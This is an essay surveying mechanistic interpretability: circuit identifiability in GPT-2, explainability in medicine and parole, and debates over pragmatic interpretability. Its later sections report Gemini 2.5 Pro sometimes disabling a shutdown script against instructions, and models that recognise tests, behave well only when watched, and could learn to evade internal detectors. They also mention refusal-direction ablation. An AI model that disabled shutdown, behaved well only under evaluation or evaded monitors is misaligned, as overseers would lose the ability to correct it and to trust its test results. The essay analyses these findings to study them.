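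*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers have not agreed on what models are supposed to converge to, and that similarity depends on the test items as well as on the models. For example, if the pictures show only beaches and kitchens, any two competent networks will group the beaches together.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports a technical challenge to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from Gröger and colleagues' *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), and adds a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If two things usually occur together, correlations alone can't show which of them an internal state represents. Suppose one network detects collapsed lungs and another detects chest drains. If nearly every patient with a collapsed lung in the test had a drain, both networks would group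 the X-rays the same way and score as well aligned.

Two networks can represent their inputs in the same way and still compute with those representations differently, as the clock and pizza networks do. A representation shows what information is available at one stage, but not how the network produces the next stage from it, which is also part of the algorithm. Theorems by Yamins and Nayebi show that comparing every layer narrows the range of possible algorithms, but most of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from comparing one set of activations per model.

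### Two systems with the same output

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), constructs two small systems that behave identically in one experiment. The first is a recurrent network, in which influence can travel in loops. It has four units that are either on or off, and at each step a unit turns on if an odd number of the other three were on. The four units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second is a chain in which the first unit is on or off at random and each later unit correctly copies the one before it 69.7% of the time.

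The experimenter sets the first unit and reads the output two steps later, from the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain. Without mistakes, the recurrent network would always return the value it started with. Units 2, 3 and 4 all take unit 1 into account, and the effects of the other starting values cancel out. With mistakes, the starting value comes back 57.8% of the time. In the chain, the value arrives correctly if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

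$$0.697^2 + 0.303^2 \approx 0.578$$

The evidence from a trial is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the outcome under the two systems. In this experiment the two probabilities are always equal, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Repeating the experiment therefore gives no evidence for one system over the other, however many trials are run.

He and colleagues derive a general rule for what such experiments cost. Suppose someone wants to establish a claim about a mechanism and accepts a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it when it is false. The average number of trials needed is at least

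$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ is the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. The nearest is the hardest to rule out, so it sets the price. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim.

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. He and colleagues report that recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, which implies 3/17, or about 0.18 nats per trial. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Recording all four units takes about four trials, which implies about 0.75 nats per trial. Both figures allow for a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time.

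One unit is enough to tell the two systems apart because unit 2 in the chain copies unit 1, while unit 2 in the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. If exactly one of units 3 and 4 starts on, the two systems lead to opposite predictions for unit 2. But the figure of 0.18 nats applies only to this pair. To show that a system is recurrent when it might be anything else, an experimenter would also have to rule out alternatives that behave more like it, which could take many more trials.

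The two systems also behave identically only at a delay of two steps. After four steps, the set-up implies that the recurrent network still returns its starting value about 51.2% of the time, while the chain no longer holds that value and matches it only half the time. Behaviour could therefore settle the matter here, though telling the systems apart from these outputs would take about 10,000 trials. But He and colleagues also prove that, for every recurrent network and any single delay an experimenter chooses, there is a feed-forward network, one without loops, that matches it at that delay. Donders measured response times for a similar reason.

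He and colleagues chose these systems because integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, gives them very different scores. The score is how much influence over its own states a system would lose if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero, so testing the outputs at two steps can't show which score a system has.

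Recording from inside a network doesn't always identify its mechanism either. In some networks with two hidden units, an experimenter can infer only the product of the hidden units' reliabilities from the recorded units, where reliability runs from 0 for useless to 1 for perfect. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, however long the experimenter records. A single intervention that sets one of the hidden units distinguishes the two pairs.

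### How many parts does a circuit need?

In the same preprint, He and colleagues trained 30 larger recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to detect whether a string of six binary digits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were right every time. To find out which units represent whether the number of ones so far is odd, they let a network read three digits, replaced some units' activations with those from a different three-digit sequence, and let it read the rest of the string.

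For example, suppose the network reads 101, the replacement activations come from 100, and the last three digits are 010. The correct answer is odd for the original string, which has three ones, and even for the replacement string, which has two. The swap succeeds if the network answers "even". The size of the circuit is the smallest number of units for which swaps succeed more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

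He and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. This time they swapped attention heads, and the table shows the success rate of the best pair and the best three heads.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
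|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

These counts depend on the threshold, and raising it from 90% to 91% would change three of the six. The number of swaps needed to confirm a result grows with the inverse square of its distance from the threshold. GPT-2 small exceeds 90% by half a point and took a median of 93,916 swaps, while seed 81 exceeds it by 7.5 points and took 391.

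Researchers often skip this work and estimate the circuit size from a small batch of prompts. When He et al. did this with 100 prompts, they accepted false claims 38% of the time when the claims were off by half a percentage point.

The preprint concludes that equally accurate networks implement different circuits. The circuits do differ in their number of parts, but the five seed models seem to have converged on fairly similar ones. At 90%, each model needs exactly two heads, which are in layers 8 and 10 in four of the models and in layers 8 and 9 in the fifth. A circuit of three parts can also run the same algorithm as a circuit of two, so the counts don't show that any of these networks work in fundamentally different ways.

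Models that differ in more than their random seed can diverge further. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested similar sentences on three language models that each use about a billion weights per token. All three gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in at least 99.6% of cases. Xu then disabled groups of attention heads, chosen by which tokens they attend to, and measured the change in how often each model ranked the right name first.

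| Heads disabled | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that attend to the previous token | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Those that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Those that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different group of heads. Some individual figures are weak evidence, because disabling random heads in the same layers lowered OLMo's accuracy by about ten points in one comparison, but the differences between the models are too large to be noise. In Pythia, accuracy rose when Xu disabled the heads that attend to the right name, so a plausible pattern of attention is poor evidence that a head contributes to the answer.

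Xu's results may depend on the choice of prompts. In Xu's test, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 99.6% in the test by He and colleagues.

### Several circuits in one model

A single model can also contain more than one set of parts that can perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, divided GPT-2 into about 32,500 connections between its components and looked for a small set that could complete the sentences about names with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

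The first set had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both were right 100% of the time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in the two sets combined. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the actual overlap is roughly twice that, though still very small. They went on to find 20 such sets, and the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. One set had only three connections, and none of the three was essential, since the search could find another good set without it.

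Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many, and that researchers should stop calling it the mechanism for a task. That advice about naming is sensible, but it is less clear that the full model uses all the circuits they found. When they removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. The remaining model still had 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections, but these evidently couldn't do the task there. The search also selects connections largely by how well they perform alone. Judging a circuit by its score therefore has the same problem as judging a network by its score, because a circuit can be able to do a task without being what the model relies on.

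He and colleagues got a more definite answer for GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence. Among the 14 most influential heads, only one group of three reached 90%. He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and asked which heads carry the name to the end of the sentence, while Chen and colleagues switched everything else off and asked which connections are enough. The first question can have one answer and the second many without contradiction. Researchers can also establish that some set of at most three heads is enough without claiming to have found the only circuit, since this remains true however many other sets exist.

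*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) raised this problem using much simpler models and tasks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises the result as a many-to-many relationship, in which one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. Researchers therefore can't count on a single answer, whether they look for a proposed algorithm in the network or start from a circuit and try to interpret it.

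One circuit can match two algorithms, even if it is a single unit. Suppose a unit is active when at least one of its two inputs is active. If we read "active" as "true", the unit computes OR. If we read "active" as "false", its output is false when at least one input is false, so it computes AND. Recording from the unit or intervening on it gives us no reason to prefer either reading. We can only choose between them by looking at how the rest of the network uses these values, and sometimes both readings work there too.

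### Testing whether two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two models without first working out what either does. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This can't be checked directly, so they use an approximation they call congruity.

They start with models A and B and make a variant of A by altering parts that don't affect the task. The variant should still have A's interpretation. They then check whether its representations are more similar to A's or to B's. If A and B really share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to B about half the time. They do the same with a variant of B, repeat the whole procedure $n$ times, and calculate

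$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of times a variant was closer to its own original. With 100 repetitions there are 200 comparisons. If variants are closer to their originals in 100 of them, the score is 1, and if they are closer in all 200, it is 0. A result of 130 gives 0.7.

This makes similar representations somewhat stronger evidence that two models use the same algorithm. A similarity score is hard to interpret by itself because nobody knows how similar two models with the same algorithm should be, and the variants provide a standard for comparison.

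Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and checked the result, and two detected duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high for networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 is reasonable, because sorting upwards and sorting downwards are the same method at one level of description but not at another.

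They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

The evidence from language models is weaker than that from the hand-written networks. Models in the same family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their representations alike even if their algorithms differed. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva also had to know which parts of a model don't matter for the task. They took this from published circuits, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that another search could have classified the parts differently. A more demanding test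 would use trained networks with the same architecture and data but different algorithms, such as the wide transformers with ordinary attention, some of which learned the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm.

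## When an explanation needs the mechanism

The kind of explanation people need of how a network works depends on what they want it for. Most people who ask don't need to know exactly which attention heads carry out a task.

Suppose a hospital is considering a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The manager wants to know how often it will be right next month, and its accuracy on last month's patients is a good guide. A manager at another hospital, with different scanners, needs to test it on her own patients. If the network starts missing cases, an engineer has to find the cue or component responsible. A patient who is sent home may want to know why, and a researcher may hope that the network has picked up a sign of pneumonia that doctors don't know about. Emily Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) cites a similar point by the philosopher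 Carlos Zednik, who holds that whether a model is a black box depends on the type of question a particular person asks about it.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Philosophers who defend black-box models in medicine argue that networks should meet the same standard as these drugs, which requires careful testing of whether a network works but not knowledge of how it works.

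They also point out that treatments based on plausible mechanisms have harmed patients. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more lung cancer than the comparison group and more of them died, so the researchers stopped the trial early. A hospital that chose a less accurate network because its doctors could follow the reasoning might also harm patients by missing disease.

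The comparison with drugs sets a high standard of evidence, though. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas many networks have only a score on held-out data, and the X-ray networks that exploited the hospital's identity scored well on such data. Defenders of the comparison therefore want trials against current practice, tests on several datasets, and approval only for the uses tested. Unlike a drug, which stays the same from year to year, a retrained network can behave differently with the same score, so each new version needs its own evidence.

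Rich Caruana's group described a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The predictions were right about who would die under the hospitals' usual care, but using them to decide who could safely wait would have been dangerous.

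A doctor could discover this problem without examining the network's internals, by giving it pairs of records that differ only in whether the patient has asthma. A readable model would make the odd result easier to notice, but neither method would explain it, because the explanation depends on how hospitals treat asthma.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but doesn't extend it to every medical system that lacks an explanation. This distinction is reasonable, because a doctor who makes the final decision can combine the network's output with other evidence.

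### Reasons for a parole decision

A model's high test score doesn't give anyone a reason for its decision about one person. US courts deciding on bail and parole widely use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Its calculation is a trade secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should instead use interpretable models, which their builders restrict to a form people can follow, such as a few rules.

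People usually explain a black-box model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be perfect, because if it were, nobody would need the original. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant assessed by the original model can't tell whether his explanation is one of them.

Even if an explanation matched all of a model's predictions, it could still misdescribe how the model makes them. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race. Someone using that model as an explanation could tell a defendant that he is likely to be arrested because he is black, even though the program doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when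 it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from a program called COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through age and criminal record, but outsiders can't check.

Rudin's alternative is a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, and predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check both facts. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts, and if clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 27% chance ($0.99^{130}$) of having no mistakes. The short model also makes it obvious that the seriousness of the current charge doesn't affect the prediction. COMPAS leaves this out as well, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

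If the simple model is just as accurate, the medical argument for black boxes doesn't apply. Rudin calls it a myth that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. It attributes the field's habits to the low-stakes problems on which it developed, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising.

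Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Pixels and words are harder, though she says that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision networks without losing accuracy. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models. People who want to explain the most capable models still have to study them after training.

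Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also doesn't cover every such study, because it applies to a second model that imitates only the outputs. The formulas for modular addition, for example, could replace activations inside the network, and leaving out detail did not make them false. Nobody has an equally complete description of how a large language model reaches a decision about a person, and the model's own account may not be faithful either, as happened when a model explained how it added 36 and 59. Her advice therefore still looks right for a parole board.

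### Learning about the world from an opaque model

A researcher who uses a network to study a disease wants to understand the disease, not the network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent, rather than the model's opacity.

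She begins with a completely transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. Repeating this produces a segregated board, even though the rule allows a coin to stay where most of its neighbours are different. The model showed that fairly mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they had done so anywhere. It took years for researchers to find limited evidence that they do, and knowing whether Schelling used coins or a computer would not have helped them find it.

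Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | Task | Link to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Identify skin cancer in photographs | Strong, because doctors know a lot about how melanomas look |
| Deep Patient | Predict future illnesses from medical records | Partial, because some predictions may reflect doctors' decisions to order tests |
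| Face classifier | Identify self-reported sexual orientation from dating photographs | Weak, because many of the cues were grooming habits and photo conventions |

With five photographs of each person, the face classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But that theory doesn't explain how people groom themselves for a dating profile. The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they teach us, so Sullivan concludes that opacity can't account for the difference.

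The melanoma example is weaker than it seems. Doctors knew just as much about melanomas when a classifier relied on surgeons' ink marks, but their knowledge didn't link that network to the disease. To establish the link, a researcher has to know which features the network uses.

Sullivan partly allows for this. She says that researchers need to know in general terms what a model relies on, and that saliency maps can rule out the possibility that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them. These maps show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them, and Rudin's evidence suggests that this is often not enough. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a single picture of a dog.

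Other philosophers have replied that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network does require understanding the network better than we do now. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe the pattern in a phenomenon but not what produces it, as Kepler's ellipses do for planetary orbits. Sullivan later argued, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, that researchers need more outside evidence and more transparency when a mistake would do more harm. This moves her closer to Rudin on decisions such as parole.

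A similar dispute in neuroscience concerns networks that model the brain. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that such models can be easy to understand or accurate, but not both. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that she confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it helps us understand the brain.

Crook and Kästner give the example of a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up only two numbers, which he can do perfectly in his head, but it predicts the behaviour badly. Alice's model has five terms. She makes mistakes in the arithmetic and always leaves out the fifth term, yet her predictions are better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although he understands his model better than she understands hers.

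But the example assumes that Alice's terms stand for the five real factors. A neuroscientist with a trained network has Alice's accuracy but usually doesn't know what the network's units stand for. Better prediction alone wouldn't satisfy someone who, like the critics of Centaur, thinks prediction and understanding are different achievements. Crook and Kästner's full account of understanding also requires being able to answer many kinds of question about the behaviour and to describe how to change it.

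A study of short-term memory comes closer to meeting these requirements. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. In some of the networks, using a connection temporarily changed its strength. Networks with and without this feature coped with distractions, but those with it were less affected when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. Because the researchers chose which networks had the feature, they could learn what it does without decoding all the weights. The result supports the idea that the brain uses a similar mechanism, but can't confirm it, because a different mechanism might have the same benefits.

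### Judging interpretability by results

Knowing a model's mechanism seems most useful for repairing the model, but interpretability researchers disagree about how much of the mechanism they need. Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study that described the clock algorithm, now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda no longer hopes to reverse-engineer AI models completely. That December his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which urges other researchers to change direction too.

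The team recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", which researchers can measure on current models to track progress toward that goal. It also recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought.

This advice comes partly from the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, much like the transcoder that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers measured how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, and new designs improved the match, but nobody knew how useful a given improvement was. The team tested a practical prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, and found it mostly wrong. The features were more useful for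 discovering things nobody was looking for, such as signs of whether a model knows facts about a particular person.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a case in which the researchers explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer environment and was warned that the environment would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it did so because it had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, rather than out of self-preservation. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

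The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence, since chains of thought often omit what influenced a model's answer. The explanation is much more convincing because it was also tested by changing the prompt, and the predicted result could have failed to appear. It doesn't identify any circuit, but an engineer only needs to write clearer instructions to prevent this fault.

Google DeepMind's team also wants attempts at full reverse engineering to be judged by what they achieve on tasks. But a method can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises statements such as "I should lie now", which would do well on a test made up of such statements but miss real deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, argues that the measurements end up replacing the goal of understanding,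 because interpretability methods have to compete with black-box methods that need fewer resources, and the ones that perform better survive whether or not they explain anything.

A task can directly test whether researchers understand a model. Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then had other researchers try to discover it. Researchers can also use a claim about a mechanism to predict what an intervention will do. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

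Even so, a team could find a hidden goal by questioning the model, without learning how the goal is represented. That would be a complete success for someone who wants to know the goal. It becomes a problem only if the team presents its success as evidence for a theory of the mechanism. Taylor and Taylor objected when engineers made the same inference from benchmark scores. The practical standard is therefore acceptable as long as the task matches the claim.

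A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he presented as his personal opinion. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout reveals little, and together they can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working in future models if the people who made it know why it works.

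Gao also relies on scores. One of his tests replaces a network's activations with values calculated from a researcher's explanation and checks whether the network still performs well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit. Gao measures how well an explanation can replace part of the network, while Google DeepMind's team measures whether the work helps with something else. Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures he and his colleagues can devise.

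Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right name, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the two results are hard to compare, because the group trained new models with few connections instead of explaining an existing one. This is closer to Rudin's approach of building models that people can follow. Gao next hopes for an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

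A critic who replied to the post doubts that full understanding is possible, because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem, since researchers would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Models also show "self-repair", in which other components compensate for a disabled one, so the measured damage can understate what that component was doing.

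*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, from later the same month, proposes handing the work to another AI. The researchers train an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers questions using only that list. The researchers expect more data and computation to improve the assistant, and they cite Sutton's bitter lesson in support.

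The assistant is itself a trained network, though, so we can't tell from its good predictions how it makes them. It might predict a model's reply from the topic of the prompt, which the activations also contain, without learning much about the model's reasoning. The short list helps because people can inspect it, change a concept on it, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the assistant predicts.

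Some researchers want to know how networks work whether or not the answer is useful. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to glassmaking in 17th-century Venice. Galileo made a telescope from Venetian glass and impressed the senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which had no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar chance to study thinking, because for the first time there is a second example of intelligence and researchers can take it apart.

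A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he already wanted to know whether the Earth goes round the sun, and Bau revised the text. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but believes that too many already do. The team suggests checking after about two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable. Neither side has data on the best balance between curiosity-driven research and other research. A story about one famous success can't settle the question, because it leaves out the people whose curiosity produced no results.

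### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural evidence is weakest when a model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and misbehaves at rate $m$ when it doesn't. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour that the developer sees is

$$o = (1-r)\,m$$

A model that recognises no tests and misbehaves 0.8% of the time gives $o$ = 0.8%. A model that recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves only in the rest, 8% of the time, gives the same $o$. The second model is ten times as likely to misbehave in real use, provided it doesn't mistake real use for a test.

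More tests of the same kind don't solve this. If a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, the developer can be 95% confident that $o$ is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises 99% of the tests, $m$ could still be as high as 30%. As with the early epidemic data, the developer can estimate a combination of two quantities from the results, but neither one separately.

Anthropic faced this problem with its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0% because the new model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Google DeepMind considers it very difficult, at least in the long term, to solve this by making the tests more realistic.

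Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic intervened on the model's activations instead, using a steering vector. To make one, researchers record the activations for two prompts that differ in the relevant way, such as one that looks like a test and one that looks like real use, and subtract:

$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{real}}$$

They then replace the model's activations $h$ with $h - \alpha v$ as it runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For instance, if two units have activations of 3 and 1 for the test prompt and 1 and 1 for the real one, then $v$ is (2, 0), and subtracting it lowers the first unit's activation and leaves the second unchanged. With the vector subtracted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8%.

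The team obtained its most effective vector from a single pair of prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites this in support of his team's approach, since the simple method worked better than more complex ones. Sparse autoencoders didn't beat it, despite years of work on them. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

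The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use. Steering only partly removed the recognition of tests. If the model still recognised half of them, the formula above would put $m$ at 16%. But subtracting a vector could also cause some misbehaviour by disrupting the model in other ways, which would make 8% too high. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would test this. If these also raise the rate, recognition of tests is not the whole explanation.

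Researchers can also try their methods on models whose true behaviour they know. Google DeepMind's post mentions work by Hua and colleagues, who used additional training to study test recognition in a model with public weights. If researchers have trained a model to behave differently in tests, they can check whether steering reveals that behaviour. A method that fails on such a model is unlikely to be trustworthy on others. Success is weaker evidence, because a model that learned to recognise tests on its own may do so differently.

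Partial knowledge of the mechanism was enough to show that the score of 0% was misleading. To show that a model is safe, a developer would also have to establish that it has no other way of recognising tests, and a single vector isn't enough to establish that. Gao's argument for full understanding is most persuasive here, because it concerns cases where we can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it is acting well or scheming.

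Using the signal can also make it less reliable. If developers train a model until a detector inside it no longer finds signs of test recognition, the model may have stopped recognising tests, or it may have learned to represent them in a way the detector misses. Both would look the same to the developers. It is safer to use the detector only to check the finished model. Even then, developers who discard each version that fails and try again are selecting for models that pass the check, though this puts less pressure on the model to evade the detector than training against it directly.
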